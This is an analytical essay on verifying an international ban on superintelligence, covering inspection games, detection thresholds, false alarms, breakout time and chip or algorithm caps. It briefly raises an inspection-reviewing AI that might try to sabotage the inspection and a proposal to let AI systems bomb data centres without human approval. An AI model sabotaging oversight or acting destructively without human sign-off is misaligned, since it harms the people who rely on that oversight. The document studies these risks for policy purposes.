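The budget must also cover failures to stop projects that inspectors detect. If inspectors detect 90 per cent of projects but other states stop only 90 per cent of those, 19 per cent of all projects get through and the risk almost doubles, to 1.9 per cent. In the stricter case, a response that failed once in a hundred times would exceed the budget even if detection were perfect.

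The formula should also use the detection rate for the route a cheat is most likely to choose, not an average across routes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a verification system is roughly as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part is, because a rational cheat will choose the route where inspectors are least likely to notice. Suppose inspectors would catch 99 per cent of attempts to divert new chips and 95 per cent of attempts to misuse declared data centres, but only 60 per cent of projects that use old, undeclared chips. The relevant figure is then close to 60 per cent, unless the third route is so slow or expensive that a cheat would choose another.

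### How much detection would deter cheating?

The risk budget treats the chance of an attempt as fixed, but a government is less likely to cheat if it expects others to notice. Mathematicians study this with inspection games, models in which an inspector with limited resources faces somebody who may want to break a rule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces them to Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn's work on arms treaties during the Cold War. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) says the inspector's first aim is to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible.

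The simplest version needs only two payoffs. A government gains *G* if it cheats and nobody detects it in time, and loses *L* if somebody does. If the probability of detection is *d*, cheating stops being worthwhile when

*d > G ÷ (G + L).*

If the prize and the penalty are equally large, the chance of detection has to be above 50 per cent. If the prize is worth twenty times the penalty, it has to be above 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 per cent. If the violator only has to stop, with no penalty, *L* is zero and only certain detection will deter it. Iklé made this objection to purely "restorative" measures.

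A heavier penalty can therefore make up for weaker detection. Raising the penalty from a twentieth of the prize to its full value would deter violations as much as raising the chance of detection from 50 to 95 per cent. But the proposals for monitoring chips cover penalties in much less detail than sensors. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, acknowledge that they do not specify what response would deter a violation.

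In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) solved a fuller game in which a leading AI power and a follower six months behind agree to pause. Each country gets 2.5 units of value from cooperating, 3.2 from a successful secret breakout and 1.0 from the open race that follows if the other side finds out in time. Compared with cooperating, a cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. At that detection rate, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time.

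Krass described a similar gap in the debate about nuclear test bans. Somebody who wants assurance that no test goes unnoticed might ask for a 90 per cent chance of detection, while somebody who wants to deter tests might settle for 30 per cent. The lower figure was defensible for test bans because one small undetected explosion would seldom change the balance of power. Under a superintelligence ban, a single failure of deterrence could be decisive. A leader may misjudge the odds or be willing to gamble, so other states would also need a good chance of catching a project that deterrence had not prevented.

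That extra protection could be expensive. In Gan's example, cutting a breakout's chance of success from 68 to 10 per cent takes about six times as much monitoring as deterring one, and more than three times as much as either country would be willing to pay for. The values and prices are assumptions, so the ratios may be far off. Still, it is quite possible that governments would pay for enough monitoring to discourage a calculating rival but not enough to catch a reckless one.

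Sometimes no amount of monitoring deters cheating. If the two countries are equally advanced and any lead is decisive, a secret advance succeeds as soon as it begins. Deterrence can also fail if the threatened response is too dangerous to carry out. In one version of Gan's model, an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the country that has kept its promise would rather keep waiting than race. The cheat knows this, so the threat does not deter it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. Sabotage avoids this problem because the state that carries it out need not build superintelligence itself.

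Inspection games also show how a violator can exploit the inspectors' rules. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) examines a way to check submarine reactors by measuring antineutrinos from their fuel. Because the inspectors want to keep false alarms below 5 per cent, a host country can choose an arrangement that forces them to raise the alarm threshold, which makes a real diversion harder to detect. The inspectors therefore have to plan for the least favourable arrangement the host could choose.

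If a long record of compliance convinces inspectors that nobody is cheating, they have a reason to save money by inspecting less, and cheating then becomes attractive again. One remedy is for the inspector to commit to an inspection plan in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) credits this approach, called inspector leadership, to the mathematician Michael Maschler. A ban lasting decades would probably need such a commitment, with a budget that governments could not easily cut after ten years without a detected violation.

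Krass thought the simplifications in these games made them hopelessly inadequate for real verification problems. He was right that their numbers are inadequate, since nobody can measure what superintelligence would be worth to a government. The games are more useful for working out which assumptions a claim about deterrence depends on.

### Would leaders who fear superintelligence want to cheat?

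Scher and colleagues describe the incentives to defect from their agreement as "illusory", because they think everybody would lose a race to superintelligence. If all leaders believed this, few would attempt a covert project. The assumed chance of an attempt affects the required standard of detection more than most other assumptions do. In the first risk budget, lowering that chance from 20 to 2 per cent would keep the risk at 1 per cent with no detection at all.

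A technology that is bad for the world can still look attractive to the government that builds it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that states might cheat partly because the developer gets most of the benefits of more capable AI, while all of humanity shares the risk of catastrophe. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the decision to defect likewise depends on whether a better chance of winning the race is worth the greater risk of catastrophe.

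The deterrence formula can include this risk. Suppose again that the prize is worth 20 units and the penalty is one unit. Suppose also that the leader considers losing control of the AI a loss of 100 units, five times the value of the prize.

| Leader's estimate of the chance of losing control | Expected gain if nobody detects the project | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 20 | 95 per cent |
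| 10 per cent | 8 | 89 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 2 | 67 per cent |
| 20 per cent | −4 | None |

A leader who sees more than about a one-in-six chance of losing control has no reason to cheat, whatever the inspectors do. But a leader who puts the chance at 10 per cent is almost as hard to deter as one who sees no danger at all, so moderate fear would do little to lower the standard for detection.

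Fear may also affect where governments set the limits more than whether they obey them, since they would be tempted to go slightly above even a low limit. But a government that had just accepted large economic losses to stop AI would probably be sincere, and some governments keep their promises even when breaking them would benefit them.

History is only a limited guide. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can sign a treaty without sharing its purpose. But Soviet leaders presumably expected to control their weapons. No state has yet had to decide whether to cheat on a ban on something that its own leaders thought would probably kill them.

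Scher and colleagues do not rely on everyone fearing superintelligence. Their draft allows the use of force, partly to deter governments that wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them. They also expect some people on a secret project to be frightened enough to report it, which could help even if the ruler was not afraid. They acknowledge that governments might suspect each other of cheating unless detection seemed likely. A government that suspected others could start a covert project purely as insurance.

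Widespread fear would probably make attempts much rarer. But a ban might have to outlast several changes of leadership in every capable state, and one confident leader would be enough to break it. It would be unwise to set the chance of an attempt close to zero just because the leaders who signed the ban were sincere.

### How many alarms would be real?

The number of false alarms depends on how many innocent sites inspectors check. Suppose they check 1,000 sites, one of which hosts a covert project, with a test that has a 95 per cent chance of flagging the guilty site and a 1 per cent chance of flagging each innocent one. They should expect about one real alarm and ten false ones. Even with a test this good, only about one alarm in eleven is real, because innocent sites outnumber the guilty one by 999 to one.

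Even this assumes that somebody is certainly cheating. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that a covert project exists, about one alarm in 54 is real. Aiming for near-certain detection could increase the share of alarms that are false. If inspectors had to accept a 10 per cent false-positive rate to reach 99.75 per cent detection, they would get about 100 false alarms for each real one, even if a violator were certain to exist.

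A second, independent check solves much of this problem. If inspectors gave every flagged site another test with the same error rates, they would expect only 0.1 false alarms to remain, and nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be real. The chance of detecting a real violation would fall slightly, from 95 to 90 per cent. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes this approach for finding nuclear warheads on satellites. The first check has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of finding a single warhead in a whole constellation. It should wrongly flag at most about ten satellites, which a second spacecraft would then examine from closer range or with a stronger beam.

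Second checks would be harder to arrange in AI inspections. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would have to admit up to 20 challenge inspections a year, or 40 for the United States and China together. Monthly tests of the 1,000 sites would produce about 120 false alarms a year, so inspectors would have to resolve most of them by other means, such as questions, documents or satellite images. The second check would also need to use different evidence from the first, or an innocent site might fail both.

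Governments may correctly draw different conclusions from the same alarm. The one-in-eleven figure applies if a government initially gave each site a one-in-1,000 chance of being in violation. A government that already gave a particular site a one-in-20 chance should raise that to 83 per cent after the same alarm. Governments can also reason badly. Krass recounts that during the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, some Americans took the lack of evidence of large Soviet deployments as a sign that deployment was imminent.

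These errors become dangerous if an alarm can lead to an attack. A MIRI researcher has used "verification at gunpoint" to describe the attitude he expects from leaders who think superintelligence would kill everybody. They would tell other governments to prove, to the leaders' satisfaction, that they were not developing dangerous AI, or lose the means to do so. Inspectors would not carry guns, and he expects leaders to make such threats only with great reluctance. He also expects them to spend billions on better verification if existing methods left them unsure.

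The problem with this attitude is that it requires a government to prove its compliance. Even a cooperative government cannot prove that it has no hidden sites, so a frightened rival would judge whether it had done enough.

That judgement could favour force on rather weak evidence. Suppose a leader thinks that ignoring a real project would be ten times as bad as attacking an innocent site. If the leader can only attack or do nothing, attacking becomes worthwhile once the chance that the project is real exceeds one in eleven. After a single alarm, the chance is almost exactly that. If the suspect has nuclear weapons, the threshold should be much higher, because a mistaken attack could be a catastrophe.

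The draft contains some protection against this. Scher and colleagues would allow force only if it was necessary, proportionate and based on "credible evidence". An attacking state would have to explain its attack publicly, and the executive council would review it. But the draft does not say how probable a violation must be before evidence counts as credible, and in emergencies it waives the requirement to try milder measures first. A government that feared imminent superintelligence would surely call the situation an emergency. A safer rule would let one alarm trigger only a closer look, and allow force only when several independent kinds of evidence agreed or the suspect refused every reasonable check.

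The prospect of an attack might also encourage openness. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) modelled a strong country deciding whether to attack a weaker one that may be building a nuclear bomb. If the weaker country refuses inspection, the stronger one has to rely on noisy intelligence that the weaker one may be able to disrupt. In the model, a greater ability to disrupt intelligence leaves the weaker country worse off and makes it more likely to allow inspection. A plausible reason is that the stronger country can no longer trust reassuring intelligence. By the same logic, a state that is good at hiding data centres might have the most to gain from letting inspectors in. But the model has one strong and one weak country, while the most likely violators of an AI ban could strike back.

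### Near-certainty, or better than no ban?

One position is that a ban is unsafe unless detection is nearly certain. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A accepts that the United States and China do not trust each other, so any deal would have to be "trustless", meaning impossible to cheat. It would have to benefit each side even if the other was trying as hard as it could to defect. On this view, even a small chance of missing a violation is dangerous, because a single one could decide everything.

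No verification system can literally meet this standard. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the parties to Plan A would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. He adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change.

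Near-certainty would also be almost impossible to demonstrate. A government could test inspectors by hiding mock projects for them to find. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they detect at least 90 per cent of projects, inspectors would have to find 29 in a row. Showing the same for 99.75 per cent would take about 1,200 in a row. Nobody will run 1,200 realistic mock projects, so any claim of near-certainty would rest on models and assumptions. Even the IAEA's "high" detection probability for nuclear material is 90 per cent.

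The opposite position starts from Harold Brown's view that whether verification is adequate depends on the alternative. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. If the danger is that large, a ban that missed some covert projects could still be a great improvement on having no ban.

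The risk-budget formula can test this if the accepted risk is replaced with the risk of having no ban. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for a ban to be only as risky as having no ban, pessimistically assuming that every successful covert project ends in disaster.

| Risk of disaster without a ban | Detection needed if 20 per cent attempt and 50 per cent succeed | Detection needed if 50 per cent attempt and 80 per cent succeed |
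|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | None | 75 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 50 per cent | 87.5 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 97.5 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 99 per cent | 99.75 per cent |

Someone who puts the risk without a ban at 10 per cent should prefer a ban even if it misses nearly a quarter of covert projects. If they put the risk at 0.1 per cent, they should demand near-certain detection or, more sensibly, conclude that a ban is not worth the trouble. Much of the dispute about verification may therefore be about how dangerous AI is.

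Including the ban's own dangers in the comparison weakens the case for it. If mistaken or failed enforcement added a 2 per cent risk of an equally bad war, the 75 per cent in the table would rise to 80, and the 87.5 per cent to 92.5. Scher and colleagues also concede that their agreement would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Governments could also regulate AI development instead of banning it or allowing an unrestricted race. If regulation cut the 10 per cent risk to 5, a ban would need better detection to be worth choosing.

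A ban may also only postpone the danger. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. If both pause for 24 months, it falls to 7 per cent, assuming the danger ends for everyone once the first country finishes developing its AI. If the second country then goes on to finish its own, the chance is 79 per cent. These figures are outputs of a scenario, not forecasts, but the gap between them is a reason not to count delayed risk as prevented risk.

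The case for requiring near-certain detection is strongest for a government that mainly fears a rival's dominance. It might have won an open race or at least kept up, so a ban that its rival could break undetected could be worse for it than no ban. The case is much weaker if the government mainly fears losing control of the AI, because an open race would almost guarantee that outcome, while even an imperfect ban might prevent it.

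Scher and colleagues write that world leaders may have to decide whether it is riskier to keep the ban, when a covert project could build superintelligence anyway, or to nullify it and build superintelligence themselves. They admit that a ban in force could break down over this choice. Suppose a leader is sure that a rival has a covert project with a 50 per cent chance of success. If the leader leaves the ban, one side is certain to build superintelligence, and each is equally likely to do so first.

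| Chance that a superintelligence escapes control | Choice | Loss of control | Rival dominates | Own side dominates | Nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | Stay | 30 per cent | 20 per cent | 0 | 50 per cent |
| 60 per cent | Leave | 60 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 0 |
| 10 per cent | Stay | 5 per cent | 45 per cent | 0 | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | Leave | 10 per cent | 45 per cent | 45 per cent | 0 |

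Leaving doubles the chance of losing control in both cases. A leader who thinks escape is likely gains little by leaving and should try to stop the rival's project instead. A leader who thinks escape is unlikely could find leaving very tempting, especially if an open programme with far more chips would probably overtake the covert one. The admission is therefore a more serious problem for a ban when the governments mostly fear each other than when they mostly fear the technology.

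Better detection makes the choice less likely to arise, because leaders can be more reassured when no alarm is raised. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is cheating, and the warning window passes without an alarm. If inspectors detect 50 per cent of projects, the leader should still see an 11 per cent chance that one exists. If they detect 90 per cent, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, which few leaders would consider a good reason to restart the race.

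## How does breakout time change how intrusive inspection must be?

Inspectors who have three years to find a covert project can visit fewer places, less often, than inspectors who have three months. If the chance of detection each month is independent of the other months, a 95 per cent chance of finding a project within a warning window of *n* months requires a monthly chance of

*1 − 0.05^(1/n).*

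| Warning window | Monthly chance needed | Breakout time if a response takes nine months | Inspection that might achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 8 per cent | 45 months | Declarations, satellite images, intelligence, rewards for whistleblowers and a few spot checks a year |
| 12 months | 22 per cent | 21 months | The same, plus a register of chips, audits of suppliers, monthly visits and short-notice searches |
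| 3 months | 63 per cent | 12 months | Resident inspectors, continuous chip-use verification and automated review of research code |
| 1 month | 95 per cent | 10 months | Most AI chips switched off and under seal |

The last column is a rough judgement, because nobody has measured the monthly chance of detection that any of these measures would give. The second column is calculated. When breakout time falls by about half, from 21 months to 10, the monthly chance needed rises from 22 per cent to 95. Governments that consider an overall 95 per cent chance of detecting a decisive violation too low would need a higher monthly chance in every row. Requiring 99.75 per cent overall has the same effect as halving the window, so a 12-month window would then need 39 per cent a month.

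A faster response allows lighter inspection. If breakout takes 12 months and a response takes nine, inspectors need the 63 per cent in the third row. If states have prepared a six-week response, inspectors have ten and a half months to detect the breakout and need only 25 per cent. A government that dislikes foreign inspectors therefore has some reason to agree on penalties in advance, although fewer visits would mean accepting a quicker threat of attack.

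### What inspectors would do

Some of the least intrusive measures need almost no preparation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, and ranks whistleblower schemes and intelligence work as the best ways to find secret projects. An American scheme for reporting financial misconduct pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI scheme could copy this and also offer asylum to an informant's family. Companies could also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. Any of these measures could easily fail in a given month, but a breakout time of 36 months would give them many chances to work.

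With a 12-month window, inspectors would also need records to compare and a right to search. The right may add little on its own. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no state has ever demanded one. Inspectors of an AI ban would have to make searches routine, so that asking for one would not amount to an accusation.

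With a three-month breakout window, some inspectors would have to be on site permanently. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests similar auditors for AI companies. AI systems would review the companies' code, and monitoring software would run on researchers' work computers. In the strictest version, researchers would work in secured rooms without their phones.

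Inspectors would also have to monitor continuously what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two kinds of device that they could fit to existing data centres. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange. Sensors would measure physical signs of activity, such as power use, so that inspectors could check whether the declared work accounted for all the computing. Inspectors could test the owner's claims about that work by repeating parts of it on a small cluster that both sides had secured. RAND's researchers think these devices could probably be circumvented until engineers had developed and tested them much further, so a government that discovered tomorrow that it had only a three-month window might not be able to get the inspection it needed in time.

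With a one-month breakout time, it would be safer to take away the means of cheating. Chips could in principle be restricted to running approved AI models, but Scher notes that the closest precedent, copy protection for films and software, has a poor record. Switching chips off means nobody can use them, but it is much easier to verify, because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are drawing no power.

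The two strictest rows work best at sites that inspectors already know about. A resident inspector learns little about a warehouse in another province, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem. To have a 63 per cent chance of finding one each month, inspectors might have to search ordinary buildings and watch thousands of researchers, monitoring their phones and bank accounts as well. A short warning window would therefore extend inspection from the AI industry to much of society. If more than one project in 20 is hidden too well for any method to find, inspectors cannot reach a 95 per cent chance of detection, however often they look.

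### What access costs the host

Extra visits also show inspectors things the host has good reason to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the information against it.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Leaving out the lower value that states place on later gains, the first state will keep the agreement if

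*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k.*

Here λ is the chance that a month of secret work succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side detects the work that month, and *k* is the month's cost. *S* is what the agreement saves both sides by avoiding an arms race or war. The monitoring state can offer these savings as a reward and withdraw them after a violation. *W* is how much better off the violator is with the new weapon than if it is caught. The bracket on the left is the chance that the work succeeds or is detected, either of which ends the reward.

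Suppose that *W* is ten times *S*, and *k* is a tenth of *S*. If the project has a 5 per cent chance of success each month, and so takes 20 months on average, the monitoring state needs a 37 per cent monthly chance of detection to deter it. If the project takes ten months on average, the monitoring state needs an 89 per cent monthly chance. These values are invented, but a shorter breakout time always raises the minimum level of monitoring.

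There is also a maximum level of openness that a state will accept, because inspectors may learn where its forces are weak, recruit spies or collect targets for an attack. Beyond that level, the monitoring state would gain more by using this information than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the maximum is above the minimum openness that verification requires, and a shorter breakout time raises the minimum without raising the maximum.

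In Iraq, no level of access satisfied both sides. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment, partly because Iraq had successfully hidden such programmes before. Coe and Vaynman conclude that this conflict over access contributed to the invasion of 2003. A state that had stopped its AI research might likewise look guilty because it was protecting other secrets.

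Between the world wars, the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to agree on comparable limits for armies and air forces. France would not accept limits without inspections, and Britain feared that inspections would reveal its military weaknesses.

AI training is harder to observe than shipbuilding. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be most dangerous for the host when the forbidden activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, and when the site holds other secrets. A military data centre in a secretive state has much more to expose than a commercial one in a country with a free press, and the danger will probably grow as armed forces and intelligence agencies come to rely on the same chips as everyone else. Even a list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets.

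The model implies that if inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else, an agreement would always be possible, however short the breakout time. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn of a violation at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without an agreement, so signing would leave it no worse off. But a country that leads in AI could still be worse off, because if it halted its research while a rival caught up to the permitted level, it would be in a weaker position when a violation came.

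### Better analysis, more exposure

AI could ease this conflict by helping inspectors learn more from less access, but it could also worsen it. Daley argues that better analysis helps inspectors both detect violations and work out secrets from apparently harmless data. Regular reports on total chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who combined such reports with power records, satellite images and job advertisements might be able to estimate when the next model would be ready. The host also has to consider what better AI systems could later extract from data inspectors have stored.

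This can become a vicious circle. A government that fears such analysis hands over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which makes the host more afraid of what it will reveal. Even a new method that let inspectors do the same job with half the data would leave the host 50 per cent more exposed if it made each piece three times as revealing.

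Nobody has measured whether detection or exposure would grow faster. Daley mainly proposes designing monitoring to reveal whether the host is complying without revealing anything else, and letting the host check what inspectors collected and kept. For example, an automated reviewer could report that some code contained a forbidden training method without showing anyone the code. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Scher adds that the reviewing AI would have to resist tricks and not try to sabotage the inspection.

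Openness makes legal companies easier to supervise, but it can also shorten breakout time by giving covert projects a better start. A member of the AI Futures Project has made rough guesses about the size of this trade-off under three versions of Plan A. If companies published almost all their methods, the wider world would get 90 per cent of the information that matters for safety decisions, but covert projects could use 38 per cent of the progress in AI capabilities. If selected auditors saw the methods in isolation and passed on only agreed findings, the figures would be 40 and 24 per cent. With almost complete secrecy, they would be zero and 7 per cent.

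### Lengthening breakout instead

Governments could also make breakout slow enough for milder inspection to suffice. The September 2026 proposal modelled on the Iran deal sets a target breakout time of at least two to three years. Its danger point is AI that can improve itself without human help, or that could help someone carry out a biological attack. The proposal would cap permitted AI far enough below that point that a skilled, well-funded team would need the target time to reach it. AI that can improve itself without human help would probably come before superintelligence, so the design leaves some extra margin under the ban's definition of breakout.

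The author would reach the target breakout time by limiting both models and chips. A world that kept OpenAI's GPT-6 and allowed each owner a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that kept only Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 and allowed twice as many. He leans towards deleting the weights of at least GPT-6, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. This would also hold back competitors, because many of them train their models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation).

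Chip limits alone are a weak way to lengthen breakout time. In the simple model of breakout time, with an exponent of 0.5, halving a project's chips makes its research take only 1.4 times as long. Doubling its breakout time would require removing three-quarters of its chips. The limits would also do more against a government that broke out openly with its legal chips than against a covert project using chips that inspectors had never found.

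The authority would tighten the limits if methods or models leaked. If the agreement permits a model 20 per cent more powerful than its predecessor, and somebody publishes a method that makes AI 20 per cent more efficient, the authority might order the deletion of the newer model. If somebody released a model above the permitted level, the authority could reduce the number of chips anyone may hold. This is sound in principle, but every adjustment would take away something people were using, and their governments would probably resist.

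Models that anyone can download are a more serious obstacle, because no authority can recall every copy. The author estimates that these models are six to eight months behind the best private ones, which he thinks are one or two years from full self-improvement. A team starting from a downloadable model would therefore need 18 to 32 months at the normal pace of progress to get there. A covert project with few chips would take longer. If governments waited a year and nothing else changed, the time needed at the normal pace would fall to 6 to 20 months.

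The delay from deletion would depend on how fast a covert project could work. With 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents and about 22 million worldwide, the project would need 2.7 years to make seven months of normal progress at an exponent of 0.5, or 15 months at an exponent of 0.25. If AI also made its research five times faster, the 15 months would shrink to three. Deletion would therefore delay the project more if AI could not yet do much of the research.

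Deletion is also hard to verify. A model fits on a portable drive, so inspectors could watch a company erase its servers without learning whether an employee or a spy had kept a copy. If other governments deleted their best models, a government with a secret copy would gain a larger advantage than before. Deletion would still hold back everybody without a copy, but it is poor protection against the states with the best intelligence services.

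### When the estimate is wrong

The proposed long target for breakout time allows for error in the estimate, but inspectors who believed the estimate would search less intensively. If they aimed for a 95 per cent chance of detection within the window they expected, and breakout took only a third as long, their chance of detecting it in time would be lower.

| Planned breakout | Real breakout | Response | Monthly chance planned for | Real warning window | Real chance of detection in time |
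|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 9 months | 11 per cent | 3 months | 28 per cent |
| 3 years | 1 year | 6 weeks | 8 per cent | 10.5 months | 60 per cent |
| 1 year | 4 months | 9 months | 63 per cent | None | None |
| 1 year | 4 months | 6 weeks | 25 per cent | 2.5 months | 51 per cent |

The longer target helps because the shorter one leaves no time for a nine-month response, but it does not justify a relaxed inspection schedule. Under a schedule based on three years, detection would be far less likely than intended, even if the response took only six weeks. Governments would be safer if they set the limits to give three years of breakout time but inspected as though they had only one year. If the response took nine months, this would require resident inspectors, whom the long breakout time was supposed to make unnecessary. If it took six weeks, monthly visits might be enough.

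### Capping chips or capping algorithms

Plan A slows the improvement of algorithms but lets the supply of chips grow, partly so that developers can use safer but less efficient methods. Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates but fills its streets with dry tinder.

He calculates that if the agreement collapsed in 2033, AI progress that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks, and by 2040 it would take less than a day. Banned methods that had been published would add to the danger, since a government that defected could start using them almost immediately. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try.

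If a burst took two weeks and destroying the chips took two days, inspectors would have 12 days to notice. They would need a 22 per cent chance of detection each day, the same chance they would need each month if they had 12 months. They could reach that only with continuous monitoring and a response fully prepared in advance.

They would also have to account for a growing share of the world's chips. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents is about one chip in 220 today. It would be one in 2,000 if the world had 200 million, and one in 200,000 after a further hundredfold increase.

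Plan A's main answer to breakout is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and each country's chips would stop working without regular coded messages from the other. Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat to destroy computing power. To stop a fast recovery, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would also fall further behind the US, because its computing power would drop from about half of America's to a tenth. A president who hesitated for a few days might be too late. As one fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval, but a false alarm could then lead them to destroy much of the world's industry before anyone had checked it.

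Computing power may not speed up research as much as this argument assumes. A commenter on Forethought's essay objected that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available. If a tenth of a year's work cannot be sped up, the burst in 2033 would take seven weeks instead of two, and the one in 2040 would take 37 days instead of less than one. Inspectors would still need nearly continuous monitoring, but leaders would have weeks rather than hours to decide.

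Davidson leans towards the opposite order, with governments first freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. They could add chips later if this approach proved unsafe, whereas few would agree to destroy chips that had become valuable. He isn't sure that this order would be safer overall, because better software leaks to covert projects, and the software most likely to replace extra chips may reason in ways that people cannot read.

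A cap on chips seems easier to verify than a cap on algorithms, because inspectors would monitor factories and data centres rather than people and what they write. Many useful experiments need only a handful of chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But a chip cap that left research unrestricted would let breakout time shrink each year, so a lasting ban would need some control over both chips and algorithms.

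Governments could go further and dismantle the supply of chips. ASML makes only about 60 of its most advanced chip-making machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on the German firm Zeiss for their optics. Inspectors could watch these few firms much more easily than thousands of data centres. If production stopped and a fifth of all chips failed each year, today's 22 million H100-equivalents would fall to about 2.4 million in ten years, leaving few chips for a government to seize if it wanted to break out openly.

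Dismantling would therefore reduce the need for inspectors at legal sites. It would do less about a hidden stock of chips, which would wear out at a similar rate but give its owner a bigger advantage once everyone else had given up theirs. It would also eventually end most use of today's AI, which both MIRI's draft and Plan A are meant to preserve.

### Inspection over decades

A ban's breakout time would probably shrink even if nobody broke the limits on chips. Researchers might improve AI methods in secret, in countries outside the agreement or by accident in permitted work. Each improvement would let the same hidden chips do more. If breakout took ten years when the ban began and a response took nine months, the ban would start with a margin of more than nine years, and each improvement would reduce it.

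| Years into the ban | Breakout time if it shrinks 5 per cent a year | Monthly chance needed | Breakout time if it shrinks 10 per cent a year | Monthly chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 3 per cent | 10 years | 3 per cent |
| 10 | 6 years | 5 per cent | 3.5 years | 9 per cent |
| 20 | 3.6 years | 8 per cent | 15 months | 41 per cent |
| 30 | 2.1 years | 16 per cent | 5 months | Impossible |

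With the slower decline, fairly mild inspections would be enough for most of the 30 years that MIRI thinks a halt might last. The faster decline would require something close to resident inspectors by the twentieth year, and after about 25 years no inspection could leave enough time for a nine-month response. Inspectors would therefore need the most access after the politicians who signed the ban had retired and the public had perhaps forgotten why it was needed.

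How fast the computation needed for a given capability falls depends heavily on how well governments restrict research into better methods. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress, normally threefold a year, slowed in proportion, methods would improve by about 1 to 12 per cent a year. Over 30 years, the computation needed would fall between 1.4-fold and 27-fold. If restrictions only cut progress to a third of its normal rate, it would fall about 59,000-fold over the same period. AI systems that do research could restore much of the lost effort, because they are easy to copy and harder to find than people.

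Supporters of a ban accept that it cannot last for ever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, expects that researchers will eventually find much more efficient methods, perhaps while trying to understand existing models, or that a rogue group will get round the ban. It guesses that a permanent ban would need draconian control over what people think and do. It proposes using the time during a ban to make future human researchers much more intelligent through biotechnology, in the hope that they could build superintelligence safely. Whether or not that is realistic, a ban with no planned end would need ever stricter inspection or have to accept a growing chance of missing a covert project.

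Inspectors would need to know how fast breakout time was shrinking. MIRI has considered a supervised shadow project, limited to the number of chips a covert project could hide, that might give them an estimate. Suppose it had 500,000 H100-equivalents while normal research had 11 million. In two years it should make about five months of normal progress if the exponent is 0.5, and about 11 months if it is 0.25. In the simple model, those results would correspond to breakout times of 14 years and six and a half years, which would help the authority decide how often to inspect.

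A single project would still be a weak test, because a covert team might have better luck or a different idea. The MIRI researcher who described such a project also notes that if international supervision made this work safe, the world would probably not need the ban.

In a less dangerous version, the authority could give a team the models and published methods of, say, 2024 and measure how long it took to match the models of 2026 with a limited number of chips. The team would not have to build anything more capable than what already existed. But it would know roughly which discoveries had worked, so it would probably move faster than a real covert project, and inspectors would have to treat its time as a pessimistic estimate of breakout time.
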